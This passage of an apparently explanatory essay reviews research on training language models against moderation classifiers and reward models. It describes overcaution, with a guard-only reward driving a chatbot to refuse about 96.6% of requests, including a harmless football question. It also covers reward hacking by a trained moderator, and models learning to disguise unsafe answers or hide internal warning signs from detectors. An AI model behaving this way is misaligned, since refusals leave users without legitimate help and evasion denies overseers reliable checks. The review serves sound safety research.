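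Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internal states. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he treats the matter as an empirical question. Bronson Schoen replied in a comment that the central idea is to keep a detector out of training. Developers who train against a model's outputs can still inspect its reasoning, and then its internal states. If they train against the internal states and the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them, and developers have nothing deeper to inspect.

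Nanda answered that there are many possible held-out detectors and training may break one without breaking the others. He worries more about detectors that developers keep retraining as the model trains. If the detector stays fixed, they can probably build a new one afterwards that works. If they update it every 100 steps, the model may learn to defeat each new version until no detector of that kind works. The same concern applies to a moderation classifier that developers update between rounds of reinforcement learning.

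### How far the lessons carry over

The two sides make different predictions about the unsafe answers that a detector misses. Nanda is optimistic, arguing that training generally favors the easiest way to earn the reward, so a detector doesn't have to be impossible to fool if behaving well is easier than fooling it.

Whether it is easier depends on the other rewards. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the reward is a helpfulness score plus a safety score. A refusal gets 1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a total of 2. Undisguised instructions get 3 and −5, a total of −2. Disguised instructions that fool the detector get 3 and 1, a total of 4, so training favours them over the refusal if the model ever produces them. The two scores no longer conflict if a good refusal gets the highest helpfulness score for a forbidden request, as in the ratings by OpenAI's annotators.

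Steven Byrnes raises a harder problem in an exchange that the essay quotes. If training is powerful enough, he expects the model to find ways to fool any fixed judge. If developers weaken the training by keeping the model close to its starting point, he expects the training to stop working as other training gradually moves the model away from good behaviour. The essay proposes using several strong and varied detectors, so that an answer that fools one is likely to trigger another. It cites a few experiments in which this seemed to work, but recommends caution.

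It also suggests that, instead of just penalising an unsafe answer, developers could have a language model describe what was wrong with it, derive a general principle and train on that principle. The aim is to change the answers that the detector misses as well as those it catches. Training on proxies also has some theoretical support. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which proxy feedback provably helps a model learn the true objective. Developers would still have to show that their detector meets these conditions.

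A commenter on the essay objects that without a held-out detector, developers can't tell whether any of this has worked. The 1,000-answer example supports the objection, because the original detector catches nothing after training whether the 90 caught answers were all replaced with safe ones or all disguised. The essay's author replies that developers can also learn something by reasoning about the training set-up, and that it may be worth accepting evaluation signals that are more correlated with the training signals if this allows much more training against bad behaviour. How much this would weaken the evaluation depends on how strongly the detectors' errors are correlated.

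### How often detectors share errors

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. This measure doesn't carry over directly to moderation, because a safe/unsafe verdict has only one wrong answer, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for detectors is how often two of them are wrong about the same text.

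In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between the models' errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind the cost model in Safe RLHF, the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right on 68% of those pairs, slightly below the models' average accuracy of 71%.

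If two moderation classifiers with 90% recall had a correlation of 0.60, the second would miss 6.4 of the ten unsafe answers left after training against the first. This is only an illustration, because choosing between two answers is a different task from detecting unsafe ones.

Picking a detector from another company may not help much. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were right on just 66% of pairs. If these accuracies and correlations carried over to recall and missed answers in moderation, the weaker detector would be at least as good a check, because it makes different mistakes. After training against a detector with 90% recall, a second one with 90%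 recall and a correlation of 0.42 with the first would miss about 4.8 of every ten remaining unsafe answers. One with 66% recall and a correlation of 0.07 would miss about 4.4. (With miss rates p and q and correlation ρ, the probability that both detectors miss an answer is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).)

Researchers don't know why different models make such similar errors. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. The correlation between leading models on RewardBench barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. The possible causes it lists are overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement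 among the human raters.

Shared labels could have the same effect in moderation. If annotators consistently marked one kind of harmful answer as safe, every classifier trained on their labels could learn that mistake, whichever company built it. A gap in a shared content policy could also affect several classifiers at once, so separate models are not necessarily independent checks.

Error correlations measured before training may also understate the problem, because a model that learns to hide unsafe content from one detector may also hide it from others. Developers could test this by training a model against one detector, having people label its later answers, and counting how many of the unsafe ones each other detector catches.

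## How reward models and moderation classifiers perform on labelled content

Developers usually test a detector on a fixed set of texts that people have labelled. In these tests, moderation classifiers label single texts, while reward models usually choose between two answers. The results depend heavily on which task the detector performs and on whose content policy the labels follow.

### One set of annotations for both jobs

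The Peking University group behind Safe RLHF also built datasets meant for both moderation and reinforcement learning. BeaverTails, from 2023, already contained separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts came from the internet, and people annotated it without help from a language model. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset with 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models, and 265,000 question–answer pairs.

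Annotators judged each question and answer together, so a refusal to help with a dangerous request counts as safe. A pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories, such as cybercrime and animal abuse. Unsafe pairs also have a severity level. Individuals can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. About 73% of the unsafe pairs are moderate. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Some rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others give a single overall preference.

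Ji and colleagues trained a moderation classifier on the safety labels and severity levels, and compared it with existing tools on their own data.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 93% | 94% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 88% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard | 78% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 53% | 11% | 5.3% |
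| OpenAI Moderation API | 53% | 5% | 0.2% |

About half the pairs in the dataset are unsafe, so a detector that called everything safe would be right about half the time. The new classifier had an advantage because its training labels followed the same rules as the test labels. Its 93% score also looks surprisingly high compared with the agreement rates in quality checks, where crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 in 82.3% of cases and with the human quality control team in 85.1%. This may be because annotators saw a label and an analysis from GPT-4 before they decided, which could have made the final labels more regular and easier for another model to predict.

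The classifier was less reliable on severity. It assigned the right level in 85% of cases overall, but labelled only 64% of severe cases as severe. It may still have flagged many of the others as moderate, but a service that blocked only content labelled severe would miss 36% of severe cases.

As in Safe RLHF, Ji and colleagues also trained a reward model and a cost model on these annotations. To check the cost model, they asked people to grade the safety of answers, with grades of 3 or lower meaning unsafe. When they plotted the costs against these grades, a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which is good evidence that zero separates safe from unsafe answers on average. But costs varied among answers with the same grade, so the plot doesn't show how often the model would misjudge a single answer.

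The annotations also worked as a training signal. After training with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons. It won 88.6% when trained with the single overall preference and 63.8% when trained with BeaverTails.

### Choosing the safer answer and judging a single one

One prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers recommend phishing emails and have the label "severe harm", but annotators still marked one as less harmful. A reward model that picks that answer gets the comparison right, although a moderation classifier should block both.

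Benchmarks for reward models tend to use easier pairs. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARM* that the safety section of RewardBench pairs a refusal, the correct choice, with a harmful answer. Its successor, RewardBench 2 (2025), tests whether reward models favour the right response to requests that a language model should decline, but leaves out debatable categories. Content policies differ most on those categories, so a high safety score on either benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model could moderate borderline content.

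Identifying the safer of two answers is easier than judging a single answer, even when the answers are of the same kind. Suppose a reward model's scores average 2 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 correctly classifies 84% of single answers. In a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, the difference between the scores averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the safe answer scores higher 92% of the time.

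The gap widens if scores also shift from prompt to prompt, as the Bradley–Terry loss allows. If this shift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, the two accuracies are

single answers: Φ(1 / √(1 + s²))
pairs: Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, accuracy on single answers falls to 76%, and with s = 2 to 67%. Accuracy on pairs stays at 92% because the shift cancels. A benchmark made up of pairs can't distinguish these reward models, although the last would be wrong about one answer in three as a filter.

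### Reward models and explanations of hate speech

A text can describe harmful content without being harmful. For example, an explanation of why a post is hateful may have to name the stereotype behind it. Vecchi and colleagues tested whether reward models give high scores to such explanations. They used the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts in which annotators recorded how offensive each post was, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied.

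Four language models wrote 370,788 explanations of 30,899 posts under three conditions. They were given the post alone, the post and its offensiveness rating, or the post with its rating, target group and stereotype. On a sample of 200, crowdworkers ranked the three explanations of each post by how faithfully they explained it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the explanation written with more information won. The human figures are for offensive posts. URM and ArmoRM are general-purpose reward models, and the language model column averages four models used as judges.

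| Comparison | People | URM | ArmoRM | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rating vs post only | 48% | 58% | 62% | 19% |
| With stereotype vs post only | 60% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| With stereotype vs rating only | 59% | 23% | 28% | 11% |

The reward models tended to score explanations written with the rating higher than those written from the post alone, so extra information did not in itself lower the reward. This preference reversed when the explanation also drew on the stereotype, which Vecchi and colleagues attribute to sensitive language. ArmoRM's scores correlated at up to 0.45 with a detector's rating of the text as non-offensive, and at −0.40 with negative sentiment. Sanitised explanations also received rewards 37% higher on average, but that percentage depends on where a reward model's zero lies, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

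People only modestly preferred explanations with more information. Crowdworkers put all three explanations in the expected order for only 21% of offensive posts, compared with 17% by chance, and quality checks removed many of their rankings. A reward model is therefore not always wrong to prefer the explanation without the stereotype. But URM and ArmoRM chose the explanation with the stereotype less than half as often as people did.

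Vecchi and colleagues also built a reward model, HARM. It combines ArmoRM's scores for qualities such as coherence and truthfulness, weighting them differently for offensive and non-offensive posts. HARM favoured the explanation with the stereotype over the one with only the rating in 79% of cases, more often than people did. Its training data treated the explanation with the stereotype as better for every offensive post, so HARM learned this rule instead of the crowdworkers' more mixed preferences.

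A filter that relied on a general reward model might wrongly flag people who quote abuse to report it, though these experiments didn't test blocking. If developers used the reward model to train a moderator that explains its decisions, the same bias would give vague explanations higher rewards.

### Training a moderator with a reward

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models as moderators on three tasks from Meta's products. Each model reads a content policy and some content, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

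When the reward depended on the verdict, the moderator's reasoning shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some of it became meaningless. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because shorter explanations contained fewer claims. The researchers call this reward hacking because the moderator earned the reward for matching the label without the careful reasoning they had hoped to encourage. Accuracy also soon stopped improving.

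Their solution was to average four rewards with equal weight:

R = ¼ (verdict + format + length + rubric)

The verdict reward depends on whether the answer matches the label, and the format reward depends on whether the output has the required structure. The length reward favours reasoning within a set range of lengths. For the rubric reward, a language model or a human annotator judges whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge checks whether the moderator compared the two profile images properly.

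On one task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored an F1 of 0.61 with the full reward, up from 0.49 with a reward for only the verdict and the format. Recall rose from 58% to 71% and precision from 43% to 54%. The uncertainty ranges for F1 overlap (0.41–0.58 and 0.51–0.71), but a Qwen 2.5 model improved similarly, from 0.47 to 0.60, which makes chance a less likely explanation. For Qwen 3, adding the length reward alone did not change F1, so the gain appeared only when the rubric was added.

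Other choices mattered at least as much as the rubric. On the same task, increasing the number of samples in each training update from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. In another experiment on it, Qwen 3 reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.61 in the rubric comparison. The rubric might help less in a set-up that already works this well.

Reinforcement learning on a few hundred labelled examples often matched the results of ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues at Meta then had the untrained model judge each of 677 examples six times and kept the 61 on which its verdicts disagreed. Training on these 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Examples that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provide little signal, as do prompts whose sampled answers are all safe.

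Written reasoning creates a problem for thresholds. By the time the moderator has argued for a verdict, the probability it gives that verdict is close to 0 or 1, even if it might have argued for the opposite on another attempt. The researchers therefore sampled several chains of reasoning r for the same input q and averaged the results:

P(violation | q) = average over r of P(violation | r, q)

If three chains give 0.99 and a fourth gives 0.01, the average is 0.745, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging over four chains raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 on one task, but it requires four times as much generation, which matters more for a live filter than for offline review.

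### Scores under different content policies

The Meta team could train and test on labels from one company's policy. Public benchmarks follow different policies, and the same classifier can do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. The table shows F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* on labelled answers.

| Guard model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 |
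| ShieldGemma (9B) | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 |
| PolyGuard | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 |
| WildGuard | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 64.2 | 85.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 |

Scores on PKU-SafeRLHF range from 42.5 to 70.5, all well below the 93 that Ji and colleagues report for the classifier they trained on that dataset. The rankings also change between datasets. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, is 18 points ahead of Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 26 points behind it on XSTest. F1 also depends on how many of the texts are unsafe and how difficult they are, so the differences between columns don't come from policy alone.

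Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts texts with its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. To create the training labels, the Qwen Team split its data in half and trained several models on each half, adding extra safe examples for some and extra unsafe ones for others so that some models were stricter. The team then ran each half's models on the other half and labelled a text controversial when the models classified it differently. "Controversial" therefore marks texts near the classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily texts that people or written policies disagree about.

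The published scores still give some evidence that these texts fall on different sides of the line in different benchmarks. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (unsafe texts + all flags)

Strict mode flags everything loose mode does, plus the controversial texts. If a share f of those texts has an unsafe label, the new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2f, so 2f is above the new F1 when F1 rises and below it when F1 falls. On the Aegis prompts, strict mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 76.0 to 91.4, so more than 45% of the controversial prompts had unsafe labels. On ToxicChat it lowered F1 from 82.8 to 68.9, so fewer than 35% did. This difference could come from the prompts themselves as well as from the benchmarks' labelling rules. Annotators could separate the two explanations by labelling one set of prompts under both sets of rules.

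The modes also complicate comparisons between models. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode scored better on each one. PolyGuard averages 87.0. When one mode is used throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard. A developer can choose the mode that suits a known policy, but choosing it from the test scores gives Qwen3Guard an advantage over models with only one setting. On English answers, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode, with averages of 83.6 and 82.4 against 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the others.

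The team found that benchmarks differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label answers. They suggest that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts because the language model may still answer safely, while others are meant to block risky requests before the model answers. Two applications could therefore classify every answer the same way and still need different prompt filters.

Another approach is to tell the classifier which standard applies. For *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier on about 54 million examples from many datasets. Each example includes an instruction to be strict, moderate or lenient, chosen to suit its source, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The same text also appears with questions about related categories where the right answer is "no", so the classifier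 can't just learn to recognise unsafe text in general.

*Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, the same as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. The team also tested categories that it had defined separately from those in the training data. On these, a version trained only on public datasets had 46% recall and 91% precision. Adding training examples that a language model had written to distinguish similar categories raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 76%. The final model, which merged several versions, had an F1 of 91.3% on the test set for these categories. gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slower because it reasons before it answers, had an F1 of 94.1%.

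Data cleaning may have removed some of the disagreement between policies. The Shieldstral team removed examples when another language model's label differed from the dataset's. This removes mislabelled examples, but it could also remove examples labelled correctly under an unusual policy.

### Answers that the tests don't contain

The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF come from language models that were not trained against the classifier being tested. Such training tends to remove the unsafe answers a classifier catches and leave the ones it misses, so the classifier's recall on a trained model's answers could be far below the 94% measured on this dataset. Retesting the classifier on PKU-SafeRLHF would not reveal any such drop, because its score there would stay the same.

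A moderation classifier's F1 score can change when a different model writes the text. The Qwen Team had reasoning models respond to prompts from BeaverTails, and people labelled the reasoning and the answers. WildGuard's F1 fell from 84.4 on the original BeaverTails answers to 71.4 on this material, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 67.9 to 72.0. Different annotators labelled the two sets, so the change in writing may not explain all of the difference.

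Lek and colleagues argue that many guard models rely on a few telling phrases and are overconfident in their verdicts. Qwen3Guard had a calibration error of 0.138, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" elsewhere in a request reversed a guard model's verdict. A benchmark containing only the original wording would not reveal this sensitivity. If a similar change to an unsafe answer raised its reward, reinforcement learning could make such changes more common.

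## Training experiments with a moderation verdict as the reward

In October 2025 the Qwen Team used its own moderation classifier, Qwen3Guard, to train a small chatbot. When the classifier's verdict was the only reward, two outside judges rated almost all of the chatbot's answers safe, but the chatbot refused nearly every request in the test. When the reward also counted helpfulness, refusals fell to about 5%, but more answers were unsafe. Two research projects, TARS and SEAR, used smaller models and tried other ways to train on a moderation score without teaching the model to refuse.

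### The Qwen3Guard rewards

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter chatbot that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first ("thinking mode"). The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, some plainly worded and some disguised to get past safety training. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times. The team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since identical verdicts provide no training signal. This left 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

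This filter concentrates training on requests that the model handles inconsistently. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the prompt survives with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.95 and 8% for p = 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so the filter also removes most of the requests that the model almost always answers harmfully.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. For a prompt x, reasoning t and answer y, the guard-only reward is

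r(x, t, y) = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both t and y "safe", and 0 otherwise

A "controversial" label gives no reward, which matches the classifier's strict mode. The model's written reasoning, t, must also pass, so the reward trains that reasoning too, which would violate Zvi Mowshowitz's rule.

The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness. If W is its score for the answer, the reward is

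min(−10, W) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal
W otherwise

Taking the minimum caps the reward at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. If WorldPM gives an unsafe answer 4, a safe and useful answer 2 and a refusal −1, the rewards are −10, 2 and −5, so the unsafe answer drops from first place to last. The caps can also remove differences within each category. Two refusals with scores of −1 and −3 both earn −5, and a vague unsafe answer usually earns the same as a detailed one. A refusal can still earn the higher reward if the only alternative is a safe answer that WorldPM scores below −5.

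Qwen3Guard also supplies the refusal label. On WildGuardTest, a set of labelled answers, the 4-billion-parameter version detected 98.4% of refusals, but about 17% of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals. Training would wrongly penalise some of those answers. In the published formula, the Qwen Team defines the test for "safe" but not for "unsafe", so it is unclear whether the ceiling of −10 applies to controversial answers.

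All the training prompts were harmful requests, so the hybrid reward penalises refusals even where most content policies would call for them. The ideal response under this reward avoids the harm without refusing, for example by explaining the danger and suggesting a legal alternative. OpenAI's annotators, by contrast, preferred a brief refusal.

### What the two rewards produced

The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and the guard model WildGuard each judged whether the answers were safe, and WildGuard also counted refusals.

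| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Direct answers | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Direct answers | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking | Before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

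Writing out the reasoning made little difference. The guard-only model refused about as often either way, and the hybrid model was slightly less safe in thinking mode.

The Qwen Team doesn't specify which prompts the 96.6% refusal rate covers, so it's unclear how bad the rate is. If it covers all 2,210, the model answered only about 75 of them. Even if all 75 were harmless, it refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, most of the refusals were defensible and the rate doesn't measure over-refusal. The hybrid model's 5.3% is ambiguous in the same way. It would be a clear success on harmless prompts, but on harmful ones it would mean that the model almost never declines, which is good only if its answers are really safe.

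The guard-only model kept its scores on ordinary tasks, so it did not refuse everything. The table covers general requests (Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Mode | Reward | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
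|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Before training | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct answers | Guard-only | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct answers | Hybrid | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | Before training | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The model scored 19.5 on AIME, so it cannot have declined 96.6% of mathematics problems. It seems to have learned to refuse prompts that resemble its training prompts, which mathematics problems don't. General benchmarks are therefore a poor check for over-refusal, which mainly affects harmless requests with alarming wording.

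The hybrid reward raised the Arena-Hard score in both modes, as expected from a reward that includes helpfulness. It may have reduced knowledge or reasoning ability somewhat, since the GPQA score in thinking mode fell by 4.7 points, more than under the guard-only reward. The changes on AIME are too small to interpret, because the competition has only 30 problems and two points is less than the value of one problem.

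### Why a correct verdict can be a bad objective

A good moderation classifier passes refusals because they contain nothing harmful. This is the right verdict when the classifier is used as a filter, since a filter only has to block harmful text, not check whether the user got a good answer. But when the verdict is the whole reward, training doesn't penalize the model for refusing to answer harmless questions.

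A short calculation shows how this favours refusals. Suppose the model refuses a share f of the time and always passes when it does, while an attempt to answer passes with probability q. Training compares each reward with the average, f + (1 − f)q. Relative to that average,

refusing earns (1 − f)(1 − q)
attempting to answer earns −f(1 − q)

When 10% of responses are refusals (f = 0.1) and half of attempted answers pass (q = 0.5), refusing earns 0.45 more than the average reward, and answering earns 0.05 less. The penalty for answering grows as refusals become more common. The pressure to refuse disappears only when every attempted answer passes (q = 1).

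Training could raise q instead, since each safe and useful answer also earns more than the average. But a useful answer has to fit its prompt, while the same two-sentence refusal works for every prompt. This probably explains why refusals rose so much. If the rates in the table cover the same prompts, and all the original refusals were safe, the exact solution of the training objective would have raised refusals only from 12.9% to between 20% and 27%, depending on the judge, because it makes all safe answers more likely by the same factor. Refusals actually rose to 96.6%. The exact solution treats each answer separately, but a neural network rewarded for opening with an apology on one prompt becomes more likely to do so on others.

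Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some guard models, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, are also more likely to classify an answer as harmless when it contains refusal wording.

### Two outside judges that disagree

The Qwen Team did not use Qwen3Guard to calculate the safety rates in the table, but did use it for the graphs of safety and refusals during training. Because Qwen3Guard also supplied the reward, those graphs mainly show that the reward went up. The safety rates from the two outside judges are similar for the guard-only model but differ for the hybrid model, whose direct answers were 86.5% safe according to Qwen3-235B and 98.1% safe according to WildGuard. The team quotes WildGuard's figures in its summary of the results.

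WildGuard and Qwen3-235B already disagreed before training, when they were 17.2 points apart on direct answers. After training, they were 11.6 points apart. Qwen3-235B was the stricter judge throughout, so the gap alone isn't evidence that the model learned to fool WildGuard. Measuring the true safety rate would require people to label the answers.

Before training, WildGuard could have flagged at most 67% of the direct answers that Qwen3-235B classified as unsafe. After hybrid training, it could have flagged at most 14%. These limits come from the share of all direct answers that each model classified as unsafe, which fell from 52.5% to 13.5% for Qwen3-235B and from 35.3% to 1.9% for WildGuard. In thinking mode, the limit fell from 73% to 16%.

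One harmless explanation is that Qwen3-235B flags milder content than WildGuard does, and training removed the worst answers first. This would make WildGuard's count fall faster, although perhaps not this fast. If harmfulness were normally distributed and training shifted all answers by the same amount, WildGuard would still have flagged about 6% of the direct answers when Qwen3-235B flagged 13.5%, but it flagged only 1.9%. The calculation doesn't rule this explanation out, because harmfulness may not be normally distributed and training may have narrowed the spread as well as shifting it.

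Alternatively, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may both miss the kind of unsafe answers that remain. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, since the Qwen Team used a version of it to label Qwen3Guard's training data. If this connection made it more lenient towards the trained model, the true safety rate would be below 86.5%.

If the safety rates cover the 2,000 harmful prompts, between 232 and 270 of the hybrid model's direct answers passed WildGuard but failed with Qwen3-235B. That is few enough for annotators to read them all and decide which judge was right.

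Hybrid training reduced the share of unsafe answers by about 74% as judged by Qwen3-235B and by 95% as judged by WildGuard. This is good evidence that a moderation verdict can improve safety without mass refusals if the reward also includes helpfulness and a penalty for refusing.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

The Qwen Team changed the reward but trained only on harmful requests. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) changed the reward and also trained on harmless prompts. Their method, TARS, rewards safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones, so a model that always refuses can't earn a high reward on both.

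The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning abilities. They first trained it lightly on the reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, gave for 1,000 harmful prompts. The team then ran reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, of which 10% to 90% were harmful, depending on the run. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the rest came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

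For a harmful prompt, the safety reward depends on the output of OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

Answers that score below 0.1 all earn the full reward, so the model is free to try different safe answers. For a harmless prompt, the reward is a general reward model's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1. In both cases, the model earns no reward if it doesn't put its reasoning in the required format. The Moderation API receives only the answer, so the safety score doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning.

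In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model also began to refuse harmless questions. When a user asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might lead to an injury and offered to discuss the rules instead. In a more extreme case, it left the reasoning empty and declined. After training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the model answered the football question at length. This matches the Qwen results. A model trained only on harmful requests may still solve mathematics problems but refuse a harmless question because it contains the word "shoot".

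Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler method, scoring the harmful prompts with the general reward model too. The resulting models had a similar balance of safety and refusals, but changing the mix of prompts shifted that balance over a narrower range. With separate rewards, raising the share of harmful prompts made the models safer but also more likely to refuse, so developers can adjust that share to trade helpfulness for safety. Adding the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals without reducing safety.

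The safety tests used HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful tasks, together with automated attacks that rewrite or extend each request until a model complies. HarmBench's own classifier judged the answers, rather than the Moderation API used for the training reward. Under an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, the version trained on equal shares resisted about 90% of attempts, compared with about 82% for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses to the same prompts. Both totals combine separate figures for responses with and without properly finished reasoning. Against an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, the TARS model resisted about 94%. It also balanced safety and refusals better than Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

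These results are surprisingly good, since the Moderation API caught only 5% of unsafe answers in the tests by Ji and colleagues. TARS uses the raw scores with a low cut-off, which should catch more, but the detector probably still missed a lot of harm. Either the model learned something more general than the detector could recognise, or the initial training on DeepSeek-R1's responses produced part of the improvement. The comparison with imitation suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

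The sizes of the rewards also matter, because the model has to guess whether a prompt is harmful. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, includes a reward that deliberately favours refusals. On risky prompts a refusal earns 3 and an answer −3, while on harmless prompts a refusal earns −1.5 and an answer 1.5. If the model thinks that a prompt is risky with probability p, refusing pays more when

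6p > 3(1 − p), so when p > 1/3

A model trained on this reward should refuse a prompt that it considers 60% likely to be harmless. The reward has a separate category for ambiguous prompts, in which a refusal earns 2 and an answer 0.5. A revised version lowers the reward for refusing these prompts to −0.2, so that answering earns more. For prompts that are either risky or harmless, the probability of risk above which the model should refuse rises only from 33% to 36%. Most of the correction therefore depends on someone having labelled the ambiguous prompts as ambiguous.

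A single detector can supply both the reward for avoiding harm and the reward for not refusing. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response helps to cause harm. For borderline and ordinary prompts, which made up 60% of the 12,000 prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal. In one version, responses to borderline and ordinary prompts also earned a helpfulness score. Training Llama-3.1-8B with that version reduced the share of HarmBench requests it answered harmfully from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

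### Competing rewards for reasoning and answer

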